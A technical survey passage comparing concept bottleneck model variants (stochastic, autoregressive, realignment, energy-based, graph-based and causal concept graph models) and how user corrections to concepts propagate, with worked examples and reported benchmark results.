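Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call a set of corrections harmful if supplying the true values raises the model's expected loss on the label. They prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even in models that nearly satisfy two safeguards proposed in earlier work. These are that the residual contains the information about the label that the concepts lack, and that information about each concept stays in that concept's own variable. The proof works because the label predictor has learned how predicted concepts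 and residual values go together, including their mistakes, and correcting only one of them breaks that relationship.

They then trained models on CUB with 80 different subsets of 50 concepts and followed 512 random orders of correction in each. Some of the models had been trained to predict well once every concept was correct. In those, correcting every concept no longer did harm on average, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a state that was worse than no correction. The harm was usually small. Adding a training penalty for any single correction that raises the loss reduced the figure to 51.4%. Verghese and colleagues suggest that corrections can also do harm in models without a residual, because correcting a concept but not its correlated neighbours can give the label predictor a combination of values unlike anything in its training data. This is an argument for spreading a correction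 to the correlated concepts.

The residual SCBM also spreads the correction to the unnamed, residual variables. It models the concept logits and 20 residual logits with one joint normal distribution, which includes the covariance between each concept and each residual variable. The conditioning formula is the same as before. If "flippers" has a positive covariance with a residual variable, correcting "flippers" to present raises that variable, and the label predictor receives both changes. Marcou and colleagues also add a training term that penalises wrong labels after all the named concepts are set to their true values and the residual is updated to match.

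Label accuracy without corrections rose to 68.2% on the reduced birds and 91.8% on the reduced animals. Corrections still improved accuracy, which passed 90% on the reduced birds when the person had corrected all 22 concepts. A linear classifier given only the true values of those concepts gets 84.9%, so the model must have been combining the corrected concepts with useful information in the residual. The extra training term was essential when the residual was large. With 500 residual variables and no such term, label accuracy hardly changed however many concepts the person corrected, because the network was relying on the residual instead.

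A user trying to tell intended propagation from collateral change in such a model can at least check the named concepts against the photograph. If "yellow crown" rises after she corrects the primary colour, she can look at the crown. But if residual variable 7 rises after she corrects "flippers", she has nothing to check it against. The variable may stand for something like "lives in water", which isn't among the nine remaining animal concepts and should follow from flippers, or it may equally stand for a blue background, which should stay as the photograph shows it. It might also be a mixture of the two, since training doesn't require a residual variable to correspond to any single property.

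Marcou and colleagues suggest that the covariance could help. They plot the covariances between concepts and residual variables for two animal photographs, and the patterns differ between variables and between photographs. Such a plot could show a user which residual variables her correction will move for a given image, and in which direction, but not what those variables mean, which the paper leaves to future work.

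Her best evidence is indirect. With labelled data, anyone can check whether true corrections improve the label on average, as the paper does. That shows the residual changes are useful overall, but not whether they help on a particular image. For that image, a program could run the label predictor twice, once with the residual updated and once with it held fixed, and show her the difference. If the label changes only in the first run, the change depended on an unnamed variable. Whether that counts as damage depends on her purpose. If she wants to know how much the label depends on flippers alone, any change in the residual is damage, and the second run gives her the answer. If she is reporting a fact, some change is intended, but she can't tell how much because the variables have no names.

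The covariance can also be too weak to help. A concept and a residual variable may vary together across images because the network predicts both from the image. The predicted means then account for the relationship, the covariance for any single image is small, and correcting the concept barely changes the residual. Marcou and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Why a covariance cannot separate cause from effect

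Covariance is symmetric, so in an SCBM whose logits have equal variances, correcting bronchitis shifts smoking exactly as much as the same correction to smoking shifts bronchitis. This is appropriate when the edit corrects a report, since each concept is evidence about the other, but it is a problem when the edit represents a change in the world.

Take standardised scores for smoking and bronchitis, each with variance 1, and a covariance of 0.8. At least three different mechanisms produce exactly these numbers. Smoking may cause bronchitis, with

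bronchitis = 0.8 × smoking + noise (variance 0.36)

Smoking may cause bronchitis, bronchitis may cause smoking (with the two variables swapped in the equation), or a hidden third factor may raise both without either causing the other. Observing a bronchitis score of 2 gives an expected smoking score of 1.6 in all three cases. Forcing bronchitis to 2 gives 1.6 only if bronchitis causes smoking; otherwise, the expected smoking score stays at its average of 0. An SCBM has the same covariance matrix in all three cases, so it gives 1.6 for each.

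More data would not help, because the three mechanisms predict the same data. This is a small instance of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Inverting the covariance matrix doesn't help either, since its inverse, the precision matrix, is also symmetric. The precision matrix can separate direct links from indirect ones, but it doesn't show their direction. It can also link two concepts when neither causes the other. If two diseases are independent and each causes fever, the precision matrix links them, because among people with the same temperature, those without one disease are more likely to have the other.

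Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that people could edit the learned covariance by hand. A doctor who knows that a link is an accident of the training data could set its entry to zero, provided the matrix remains a valid covariance. This would stop corrections from spreading along the link in both directions, so she could not use it to make a forced change in smoking raise bronchitis while a forced change in bronchitis leaves smoking alone. Chen and Zhao get that asymmetry by removing the arrows into the edited concept before they compute the effect, but an SCBM has no arrows.

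## Four other ways to learn how concepts move together

The normal distribution in an SCBM can represent only linear links, where a shift in one logit comes with a proportional shift in another. Some links are more complicated. For example, a yellow breast might suggest a yellow belly in one kind of bird but not in another. Researchers have tried at least four other ways of learning the links: predicting concepts in a fixed order, training a separate network to revise them, searching for the combination that fits best, and passing messages over a learned graph. All four learn from data in which nobody forced a concept to a value, and none is presented as learning causal links, so at best they approximate conditioning.

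### Predicting concepts in a fixed order

In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced the autoregressive CBM. It uses a rule that holds for any probability distribution:

P(c₁, …, cₖ | x) = P(c₁ | x) × P(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × P(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

Each factor has its own small network, which takes features of the image and the values of all the earlier concepts. This lets the model learn that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other, which a CBM with independent concepts can't express. To make a prediction, the model draws a value for the first concept, feeds it into the network for the second, and continues to the end of the list. It repeats this 200 times and averages the label predictions.

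Corrections are awkward because they affect only the concepts that come later in the list. In the earlier example of the patient, the order is smoking, bronchitis, yellow fingers, breathlessness. When the doctor sets bronchitis to true, the model fixes that value in all 200 draws. Breathlessness rises to 0.70, because its network takes bronchitis as an input. Smoking stays at 0.30, because the model draws it before bronchitis. If bronchitis came first in the list, the network for smoking would take it as an input, and smoking would rise to 0.56. The effect of a correction therefore depends on an order that somebody chose for convenience.

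Havasi and colleagues fix this with importance sampling, which leaves the draws alone but gives them unequal weights. The weight of a draw is the probability that the model would have produced the corrected values itself, given the earlier concepts in that draw:

weight = ∏ P(corrected value of cₖ | x, earlier concepts in the draw), over the corrected concepts k

The patient smokes in about 60 of the 200 draws, and each of those draws gets a weight of 0.6, the probability of bronchitis in a smoker. The other 140 each get a weight of 0.2. Smokers therefore make up 36 / (36 + 28) = 0.56 of the total weight, the same as conditioning gives. The weights have corrected the probability of smoking even though it comes earlier in the list, and the order of the list no longer matters, provided the model has learned the distribution correctly.

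The repair works poorly when a correction is very surprising. Suppose the model gives smoking a probability of 0.01, and bronchitis has a probability of 0.6 in smokers and 0.001 in everyone else. Learning that the patient has bronchitis should raise the probability of smoking to 0.86. But in about 13% of runs, none of the 200 draws contains a smoker, and the model then sets that probability to zero. More draws would help, but sampling is already the slow part of this model.

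Havasi and colleagues tested the autoregressive model on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients, where 22 concepts such as "severe fever" determine a warning score from 0 to 15. On the birds, it got every concept right for 81.4% of inputs, against 68.0% for a CBM that also passes on hard concept values but predicts them independently. Its label accuracy was 81.7%, against 79.5%. On the hospital records, it was about two points better on both measures. After corrections, it had the best label accuracy on both datasets.

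These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the SCBM was faster than the autoregressive model and needed fewer corrections. They attribute the autoregressive model's good accuracy after many corrections to training its label predictor on true concept values.

### A separate network that revises the other concepts

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, leave the original model as it is and add a small network after the concepts. Its input is the full list of concept values, with the person's values for the corrected concepts and the original predictions for the rest. Its output is a revised list. A final step puts the person's values back, so the network can't overwrite them:

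- if nobody has corrected concept i, its new value is the network's output for i;
- if somebody has, its new value is the one they entered.

Singhi and colleagues train the network by simulating a series of corrections on each training image and penalising the difference between the revised list and the true concepts after each correction. The network can learn any dependence between concepts that helps with this task, and it needs no labels beyond those used to train a CBM.

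Confirming a prediction has little effect in this design. If the model had "primary colour: yellow" at 0.98 and a person confirms it, the input changes by only 0.02, so a smooth network will barely move the other concepts. An SCBM that uses the confidence-region rule shifts them as far as it would if the value had been a surprise.

This table shows about how many corrections are needed to reach a target when the base model is a sequentially trained CBM. On CUB, each correction sets a whole group of attributes.

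| Dataset | Target | With realignment | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Concept loss falls to a tenth | 11 | 23 |
| CUB | Label accuracy of 93.9% | 16 | 24 |
| AwA2 | Concept loss falls to a tenth | 16 | more than 60 |
| AwA2 | Label accuracy of 98% | 12 | 19 |

The gain was much smaller on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where Singhi and colleagues used eight facial attributes as concepts. The area under the concept loss curve fell only from 1.59 to 1.52, compared with 6.71 to 3.15 on CUB. They attribute this to the small number of concepts and the noise in their labels.

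They also call their method simpler and better than the energy-based model, but their experiments only compare each base model with and without realignment.

### Searching for the values that fit best together

*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, also from 2024, trains three networks that each output a number called an energy, where a lower number means a better fit. One scores how well a label fits the image, one how well each concept fits the image, and one how well a full set of concepts fits a label. The joint energy is a weighted sum:

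E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y)

The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E). Only the global term links the concepts to one another, because the concept term scores each concept separately.

When a person corrects a concept, the model holds it fixed and searches for the values of the other concepts and the label that together give the lowest energy. With 112 bird concepts, 200 species and one correction, there are 200 × 2¹¹¹ combinations, far too many to check. The model instead lets each value vary continuously between 0 and 1, uses gradient descent to lower the energy until the values settle, and then rounds them. Correcting the breast colour can make a different species fit better, which in turn makes that species' belly colour a better fit.

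The most probable combination of values may not contain the most probable value of each concept. In the patient example, once the doctor reports bronchitis, the patient is more likely than not to smoke (0.56). But the most probable full description is a non-smoker with clean fingers who is breathless, at 0.4375 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.29. Descriptions that include smoking reach at most 0.20, because smokers are evenly split between stained and clean fingers. A perfect search would therefore leave smoking at "no". That gives the best chance of getting every concept right at once, though "yes" is the better guess for smoking alone.

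The published results fit this pattern. On CUB, before any corrections, the energy-based model got 97.3% of individual concepts right, compared with 96.5% for the concept embedding model. It got all 112 concepts right on 71.3% of the photographs, compared with 39.6% for the other model. It also stayed ahead on both measures however many concepts the simulated person corrected.

However, the energy-based model's label accuracy after corrections was lower than the ordinary CBM's and the concept embedding model's. According to the paper, this is because the other two models have strict bottlenecks, so even a few correct concepts can improve the label a great deal. In the energy-based model, the class network scores the label directly from the image, and a correction doesn't change that score. Even after a person fixes the concepts, the label can still depend partly on whatever caused the class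 network's error.

### Passing messages over a learned graph

Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, learn a graph with one node per concept and a weight on each link. Each of the model's three layers has its own matrix of weights, A, which is the same for every image. A layer updates all the concept scores at once:

new scores = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) × old scores )

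Adding the identity matrix I lets each concept keep part of its own score. D contains the total weight at each node, and dividing by it stops the scores of well-connected concepts from growing too large. σ is a non-linear function. The label predictor receives the scores from the last layer.

Suppose a single layer links "primary colour: yellow", with a score of 0.2, to "yellow crown", with a score of 0.4, and the weight is 0.5 in both directions. Leaving out σ, the crown's new score is (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.33. If a person sets "primary colour: yellow" to 1, the crown's score becomes (0.4 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.60. This increase of 0.27 doesn't depend on the crown's starting score, so the score rises as much when the image clearly shows a brown crown as when a leaf hides the crown.

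The value the person entered changes too. The primary colour's score becomes (1 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 1.5 = 0.80 because the layer mixes it with the crown's score, and the published update has no step that restores the entered value. Mixing helped in an experiment without corrections, where Xu and colleagues masked or distorted some concepts and the model's performance fell less if those concepts had links than if they had none. Mixing could also reduce the effect of a mistaken correction, but it weakens correct ones too.

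The researchers compared models with and without the graph on CUB and on ChestXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays. For ChestXpert, they used 11 findings as concepts. The table gives label accuracy / concept ROC-AUC in percent, measured before any corrections and averaged over ten runs.

| Model | CUB | ChestXpert |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 78.5 / 70.4 | 66.4 / 83.4 |
| Graph CBM | 80.0 / 68.3 | 66.8 / 83.2 |
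| Concept embedding model | 80.9 / 61.3 | 66.7 / 77.9 |
| Graph concept embedding model | 81.1 / 61.5 | 66.9 / 78.3 |

On CUB, adding the graph to a CBM raised label accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered concept ROC-AUC by 2.1, both well beyond the variation between runs. The differences on ChestXpert are within that variation. Xu and colleagues say they designed the graph mainly to improve label predictions and corrections, not concept predictions. The drop in concept ROC-AUC on CUB still matters to users who rely on the concepts.

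After corrections, the Graph CBM did better than the ordinary CBM on both datasets. On CUB, it also did better than the energy-based model when the experimenters had corrected only a small share of the concepts, and about as well when they had corrected all of them. It needs one forward pass, while the energy-based model has to repeat its search.

Xu and colleagues made corrections in an unusual way in these tests, though. For each class, they averaged the scores from correct predictions and from wrong ones, then added the difference to the wrong scores instead of entering true values. On the datasets with concept labels, they changed only concepts that the model had got wrong. The results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a doctor enters a plain yes or confirms a concept that was already right.

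### What a user can tell before making an edit

| Model | Can a user read the rule? | Does the order of corrections matter? | Can a right concept become wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | No | Only through sampling noise | Yes, unless a person has set it |
| Realignment | No | Not in the default version | Yes, unless a person has set it |
| Energy-based | Partly, as average probabilities | Not if the search finds the best fit | Yes, unless a person has set it |
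| Graph CBM | Largely, as a graph | No | Yes, and a value that a person has set can shift |

The graph is the easiest rule to read because it exists before any edit and applies to every image. But the CUB graph has 679 links, and Xu and colleagues could delete 440 of them one by one without lowering label accuracy. They also replaced a learned graph with one built from 50 pairs of concepts that ChatGPT listed as highly correlated, and label accuracy was about the same (77.7% against 77.1%). So good label accuracy is weak evidence that any particular link is right. On ChestXpert, the learned graph tended to connect findings from the same label group. The researchers take this as a sign that the graph captures real relationships, but they had made the labels by sorting the findings into those groups, so training on the labels could produce the same links.

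The energy-based model has no graph to inspect, but it can estimate the probability of one bird concept given another. In the paper's test on 20 concepts, these estimates differed from the true frequencies by 0.0017 on average. A user could look up how often yellow-breasted birds have yellow bellies, but that would describe birds in general, not her particular photograph. A preview would be more useful with any of the four models. The program would run the correction, list the concepts that would change, and let her accept or reject them. This would be quick for realignment and the Graph CBM, which need only one pass.

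In their standard forms, all four methods compute the result from the set of corrected concepts, so the order of the corrections should not change the final result. Singhi and colleagues added a memory of the sequence to their network and found little benefit. Order still matters to someone who stops early, because some concepts are more informative than others. It also matters in training. When a simulated person picked concepts at random, a realignment network trained on corrections that started with the most uncertain concept did noticeably worse than one trained on random picks. A doctor who checks concepts in her own order may therefore get less help than the published curves suggest.

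Even perfect conditioning makes some correct predictions wrong. Among 100 patients like the one in the example, all with bronchitis, about 56 smoke. Before the doctor reports bronchitis, the model gives each patient a 0.30 probability of smoking and classifies them all as non-smokers, which is right for 44. Afterwards it raises the probability to 0.56 and classifies them all as smokers, which is right for 56. Accuracy rises by 12 points, but 44 predictions that were right are now wrong. The rise in probability is intended propagation for all 100 patients because the evidence supports it, but a doctor who reads only the yes-or-no prediction would be misled about 44 of them.

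All four papers rely mainly on averages, which hide such losses, as they did for the SCBM. The share of images with every concept right is a stricter measure, because one wrong concept is enough to exclude an image. The energy-based model scored well on this measure after corrections, but it was already far ahead before them, so its lead doesn't show how many concepts the corrections made wrong.

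The choice of datasets also makes spreading a correction look safer than it may be elsewhere. Havasi and colleagues followed Koh and colleagues in giving every bird of a species the same concept values by majority vote, so a raven is labeled as having black wings even if its wings are out of sight. AwA2 also uses one list of concepts per animal. With labels like these, a model that identifies the species and fills in its usual features nearly always matches the labels, even where the photograph shows something else. CelebA labels each face separately, and there the energy-based model got all the concepts right on 47.8% of images, against 47.3% for the best competing model. CelebA's small number of concepts may partly explain this narrow lead, as it may for realignment, but patients are more like faces in this respect, because two people with the same diagnosis can have different symptoms.

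## Causal Concept Graph Models: spreading a correction down a learned graph

The links that an SCBM learns have no direction. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, the Causal CGM, that learns a directed graph from ordinary labelled examples. Because the graph is directed, an edit changes only the variables downstream of it.

"Causal" here refers to the model's own computation. An arrow from "lipstick" to "attractive" means that the network uses its estimate of "lipstick" to compute its estimate of "attractive", not that lipstick makes people attractive. Dominici and colleagues want to remedy what they call causal opacity, the difficulty of finding out which steps inside a network lead to which others. They distinguish this goal from causal discovery, the search for causes in the world.

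### Two copies of every variable

An ordinary CBM has a fixed division between the concepts and the label. A Causal CGM has none. The label is one more variable, and any variable may help to predict any other. This creates a difficulty, because if smoking helps to predict bronchitis and bronchitis helps to predict smoking, the network can't compute either one first. Dominici and colleagues get around it by giving each variable two copies:

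1. An encoder turns the image into two vectors for each variable i. One vector, c⁺ᵢ, represents the variable being present in this image, and the other, c⁻ᵢ, represents it being absent.
2. A small classifier turns these vectors into a first estimate, v′ᵢ, between 0 and 1.
3. A second network computes the final value, vᵢ, from the first estimates of all the other variables. Each one enters as the mixture v′ⱼ c⁺ⱼ + (1 − v′ⱼ) c⁻ⱼ, multiplied by a learned weight for the link from j to i.

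Arrows run only from first estimates to final values, so the graph has no loops even if smoking and bronchitis each help to predict the other. When a person sets a variable to "yes", its value becomes 1 and only the vector c⁺ remains in the mixture. That vector comes from the image, so setting lipstick to "yes" sends a somewhat different signal for each face.

The training loss has three parts:

loss = (error of the first estimates) + λ₁ × (error of the final values) + λ₂ × (penalty on loops in the graph)

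For the second part, Dominici and colleagues feed the true labels into the second network instead of the first estimates, so the network learns from the start how to respond when somebody enters a true value.

### Learning which arrows to keep

The link weights form a matrix M with one entry for each ordered pair of variables. Dominici and colleagues start each entry from a conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one variable remains once the other is known:

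H(vᵢ | vⱼ) = −Σ p(vᵢ = b, vⱼ = c) log p(vᵢ = b | vⱼ = c), summed over b and c in {0, 1}

They chose this measure because it differs between the two directions, but the difference has nothing to do with cause. For any two yes/no variables, H(vᵢ | vⱼ) − H(vⱼ | vᵢ) equals H(vᵢ) − H(vⱼ), so it depends only on how close each variable is to an even split. If the probabilities in the patient example were frequencies in the training data, the entropy of bronchitis given smoking would be 0.55 and that of smoking given bronchitis 0.54. The first is slightly larger because bronchitis, at 32%, is closer to half than smoking, at 30%.

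The published formula also seems to leave out a step. Conditional entropy is zero when one variable determines the other, so the formula as written would give the most useful links the lowest starting weights. The trained models did learn these links, so the program probably rescales the entropies first.

Training then adjusts the weights, and a threshold γ removes the weak ones: any entry of M below γ becomes zero. The threshold starts at 0.1, and the model learns its value too. The result is the matrix A, to which the penalty on loops applies:

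penalty = Tr[(I + (β/k) A∘A)ᵏ] − k

Here k is the number of variables, β is a positive constant, and A∘A is A with every entry squared. Multiplying a matrix by itself adds up the paths through the graph, and the trace (Tr) picks out those that return to their starting point. With two variables, β = 1 and a weight of 0.5 in both directions, the penalty is 0.031. If either weight falls to zero, so does the penalty. Training therefore favors keeping only one direction for each link. If a loop remains, the program deletes its weakest link before making predictions.

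Dominici and colleagues also used an optional training term that rewards the model when forcing a randomly chosen variable on or off makes a large difference to the others. On dSprites, a set of simple images of shapes, this term raised the average effect from 6.9% to 17.5%, while accuracy hardly changed (99.6% without the term, 99.4% with it). Two models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ by a factor of about 2.5 in how far an edit moves the other variables. On the CelebA celebrity photographs, the term had little effect.

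### Corrections and do-interventions both travel downstream

At test time, the program unrolls the graph. It uses the image to predict the root variables, which have no arrows into them. It then computes their children from the roots' final values, the grandchildren from the children, and so on. A parent's final value can replace its first estimate because both copies stand for the same variable. The proof of this assumes that every variable's true value is known, as it is in training.

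The smallest test set in the paper, Checkmark, shows how an edit travels. Each example has three numbers, a, b and c, and the concepts record whether each is positive. The number c always has the opposite sign to b. The model learned two rules:

- c is positive if b is not;
- the label d is true if a and c are both positive.

Suppose a is positive and b is negative, but the model predicts that b is positive. It then gets c and d wrong as well. If a person corrects b, the program recomputes c and then d, so one correction fixes three values.

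Now suppose she checks c instead. Correcting c repairs d, but b stays "positive", even though b and c are never both positive. Conditioning would have repaired b too. The Causal CGM can't, because it computes b before c and doesn't recompute b afterward.

Dominici and colleagues allow both corrections and do-interventions, and both travel only downstream. For a do-intervention, the program also sets the weights of the arrows into the edited variable to zero. The researchers illustrate the two kinds of edit with a graph of five variables, four of which form a chain:

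v₁ → v₂ → v₃ → v₅

Suppose a user corrects v₃ and then sets v₂ to a new value with a do-intervention. This changes v₃ and v₅ but not v₁, and it can override her correction of v₃ because the arrow from v₂ to v₃ is still there. The override makes sense if she is asking what would happen. For example, a doctor who has confirmed that a patient has no bronchitis may ask what would happen if the patient smoked, and the answer has to allow bronchitis to change. If she were reporting that the patient does smoke, the override would be a mistake, because the model would discard a finding she had already checked.

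The direction of each arrow therefore determines which corrections spread. In the patient example, the same probabilities fit both a graph in which smoking leads to bronchitis and one in which bronchitis leads to smoking. The table shows what a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly would do with each graph.

| Edit | Concept | Arrow from smoking to bronchitis | Arrow from bronchitis to smoking | Conditioning |
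|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis set to true | Smoker | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Bronchitis set to true | Yellow fingers | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Smoker set to true | Bronchitis | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Smoker set to true | Breathlessness | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Each graph handles one of the two corrections properly but misses part of the other. The reversed graph gives the right answer when a doctor reports that a patient has bronchitis, but the wrong one when she asks how bronchitis would affect the patient.

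On dSprites, where Dominici and colleagues set the rules themselves, the model that learned its own graph reversed the arrow between shape and size. In the dataset, an object is large if it is a heart on the right-hand side and red if it is a heart at the top, and the label is positive if the object is both large and red. Shape therefore helps to determine size, but the model predicted shape from size, then colour from shape. By its printed rules, forcing a small blue square to be large turns it into a heart, then makes it red, then makes the label positive. Under the dataset's rules, the square would stay blue and the label would be negative.

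If the person was reporting that the object is large, changing the shape would still be correct, because only hearts are large in this dataset. Changing the colour would be a guess, because a heart is red only if it is at the top.

### Blocking

The graph also lets a user cut off one variable's influence on another, which Dominici and colleagues call blocking. To block the influence of vⱼ on vᵢ, the user fixes the value of every child of vⱼ with a do-intervention. She can then set vⱼ to different values and check that vᵢ stays the same. In the five-variable graph, fixing v₃ prevents any edit to v₂ from changing v₅.

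The blocking test measured how much forcing a variable on or off changed the label, before and after the block. The table gives the remaining effect as a percentage of the original, where zero is best.

| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 102.6 | 100.0 | 106.0 | 100.0 |
| Causal CGM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

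The zeros follow from the design, because no effect can pass once the program has deleted every path. The other two models have no paths between concepts to cut, so fixing one concept barely changes another concept's direct effect on the label.

The percentages also don't show how large the effects were before blocking. On CelebA, the variable chosen for the test had an average effect on the label of only 0.04 percentage points in the Causal CGM that learned its own graph, so there was almost nothing to block. The effect in the CBM was 5.6 points. On dSprites, the effect was 34 points in the Causal CGM and 0.6 in the CBM.

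Dominici and colleagues present blocking as a way to remove bias. In their example, a model predicts the risk of a heart attack from age and income, and it uses gender to predict income. A user can see the arrow from gender to income and delete it. After that, changing the "gender" entry doesn't affect the predicted risk.

The prediction can still depend on the patient's gender, though. The model estimates income from the input, and if women in the data earn less than men, that estimate carries information about gender. Blocking shows that the label doesn't depend on the gender entry, but not that the prediction would have been the same if the patient had been a man, because other things about the patient, including income, might have differed too.

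### Accuracy and the effect of corrections

Dominici and colleagues measured accuracy over all the variables, concepts and label together. They also tested a second version that had to use a graph inferred from the labels by a causal discovery algorithm. This was too slow for CIFAR-10, where the concepts came from an automatic method. The "black box" is an ordinary network that predicts every variable directly.

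| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 90.2% | 99.5% | 79.6% | 94.9% |
| CBM | 90.3% | 99.6% | 79.0% | 92.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 89.1% | 99.5% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
| Causal CGM, graph from discovery algorithm | 89.4% | 99.4% | 78.4% | not run |
| Causal CGM, graph learned in training | 88.2% | 99.4% | 78.2% | 93.3% |

Using a graph usually lowers performance slightly. Causal Concept Graph Models aims for competitive performance, which it describes as within about one percentage point. Compared with the black box, the version that learned its own graph missed this target on three of the four datasets. It was 1.9 points below on Checkmark, 1.3 below on CelebA and 1.5 below on CIFAR-10. Compared with the better of the two concept-based models, it was 2.1 points behind on Checkmark, level on dSprites, 0.9 behind on CelebA and 1.2 ahead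 on CIFAR-10.

The models differed more after corrections. The experimenters first distorted the inputs so that the models made more mistakes, then supplied true values and measured accuracy only on the uncorrected variables. On CelebA, the Causal CGM's accuracy on these variables rose by about 15 percentage points after seven corrections. The CBM and the concept embedding model needed corrections to every concept to reach a similar gain.

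This comparison favours the Causal CGM in several ways. In the CBM and the concept embedding model, correcting one concept can't change another, so only the label can improve. The CelebA version has 11 concepts and a label, so after 11 corrections only the label is left to measure, which probably explains why the other two models improve only at the end. For the Causal CGM, the experimenters first corrected the concepts with the most variables downstream, but for the other two they started with the concepts that the model had predicted worst. They didn't compare the Causal CGM with an SCBM or any other model that spreads corrections, so the 15 points show the value of spreading a correction but not of spreading it along arrows.

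The graph did give a clear advantage to someone who cares only about the label, because only the label's ancestors can affect it and she can ignore the other concepts. On CelebA, three or four corrections to the Causal CGM improved the label about as much as ten or eleven did in the other models. When the model learned its own graph, the results varied a lot between training runs because each run could produce a different graph.

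On CIFAR-10 the Causal CGM improved faster as concepts were corrected, but the CBM overtook it once every concept was correct. Dominici and colleagues attribute this partly to their test, in which distorted images sometimes produced concept vectors unlike any in training. In the Causal CGM, correcting a concept selects one of those vectors, whereas in a CBM it replaces a number.

### The lipstick counterfactuals

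Dominici and colleagues also used the model to answer "what if" questions about individual faces. They keep the encoder's vectors for the photograph, apply a do-intervention and recompute everything downstream. For one CelebA face, they asked "What if I would wear lipstick?" and "What if I would wear lipstick and also makeup?"

| Variable | Original prediction | Lipstick set to yes | Lipstick and makeup set to yes |
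|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | No | Yes (set) | Yes (set) |
| Attractive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy makeup | No | Yes | Yes |
| Makeup | No | No | Yes (set) |
| Big lips | No | No | Yes |
| Female model | No | No | Yes |

The other variables didn't change. The face was still smiling, with high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth, and it still didn't have wavy hair or an oval shape.

The table can be read as a description of how the model reasons. The network computes "attractive" from "wearing lipstick", so forcing "wearing lipstick" on also switches on "attractive". A user who planned to sort photographs with this model would learn that its "attractive" prediction depends on lipstick, and she might then delete the arrow or choose another model. For this purpose none of the changes in the table is damage, because they show what she wanted to find out.

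Most of the table is false if it is read as a claim about a person, and the wording of the questions encourages that reading. Putting on lipstick doesn't put heavy makeup on the rest of a face, and makeup doesn't give anyone bigger lips or turn them into a model. "Attractive" is less clear, because it records somebody's judgement of a photograph, which lipstick might affect. The second column also describes an impossible face, with both heavy makeup and no makeup, because the model has separate variables for the two and the edit changed only one.

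Suppose instead that the person in the photograph is wearing lipstick and the model missed it. A user who corrects the mistake can reasonably expect heavy makeup too, since the two often go together in these photographs. The change in "heavy makeup" is then intended propagation, but it would be collateral change if the user were asking what lipstick would do to a face.

Even as a description of the model, the table applies to only one version. In the graph that the Causal CGM learned for itself, the arrows run the other way. "Smiling" and "high cheekbones" lead to "heavy makeup", which leads to "attractive", which leads to "lipstick". Forcing "lipstick" on in that version can't change "attractive" or "heavy makeup", because both are upstream. The counterfactuals match the rules of the other version, whose graph came from the discovery algorithm, so they probably describe that version. Both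 versions were trained on the same photographs, and their accuracy on CelebA differed by 0.2 points.

### Fidelity to the model and fidelity to the world

Dominici and colleagues argue that their graph can explain a model's reasoning even if it gets causes in the outside world wrong. In an example from their conference slides, a model predicts smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking. The arrow from lung cancer to smoking is backwards, but the model may still predict well, and a user who can see the arrows understands how it predicts.

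The paper also argues that it doesn't matter that different training runs produce different graphs. Whether smoking causes lung cancer has one true answer, but there is no single correct way for a network to reach a prediction, so a user can inspect several graphs and adopt the one she finds fairest. The paper further argues that a model shouldn't always copy the world, because a user may want a graph that departs from the data if they reflect an unfair practice. It acknowledges the resulting limitation that the graph is suitable for checking and controlling the model but not for understanding how the data arose.

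This is a good defence of the lipstick table as an audit. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, reach a compatible conclusion from the opposite concern, which is whether scientists can learn how a phenomenon works by explaining a model that predicts it. Accurate predictions show that the model's outputs match what happens, and a faithful explanation shows what the model does. Neither shows that the model works the way the phenomenon does, and Oh and Jin argue that this gap would remain even if both were perfect. They discuss explanations produced after training, whereas the graph of a Causal CGM is part of the model, but their argument still applies because a built-in graph improves only the match between explanation and model. A scientist could treat an arrow in the graph as a hypothesis to test with other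 evidence.

The defence is weaker in its claim that the graph shows the model's reasoning. Each variable passes on a vector computed from the whole image, and that vector can carry information unrelated to the concept the variable is named after. Dominici and colleagues tested the model on synthetic data in which they could withhold relevant concepts. The Causal CGM's accuracy was 85.0% with every relevant concept available and 85.5% with only a tenth of them, while the accuracy of an ordinary CBM fell. They present this as a strength, and it is one for accuracy, but it also implies that much of the information the model uses must be in the vectors, where the graph can't show it. The logical rules they extract from the graph have the same limit. They give the most frequent prediction for each combination of concepts, and the image can change the prediction in a particular case.

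The defence also doesn't cover corrections, the main practical benefit the paper reports. A doctor who corrects bronchitis wants the other values to become more accurate, not to learn how the model reasons. The accuracy of those values depends on how the concepts go together in patients. The CelebA experiment used this standard when it compared the uncorrected variables with the true labels. By that standard, the direction of an arrow matters because it determines which variables a correction can reach, so the argument that no graph is more correct than another no longer holds.

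"What if" questions about a person require even more. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* requires a reliable model of the real causes and treats an image as the result of the concepts together with unknown factors. On that view, a question about lipstick is about what would have produced a different photograph, and the arrows in the classifier's learned graph don't answer it.

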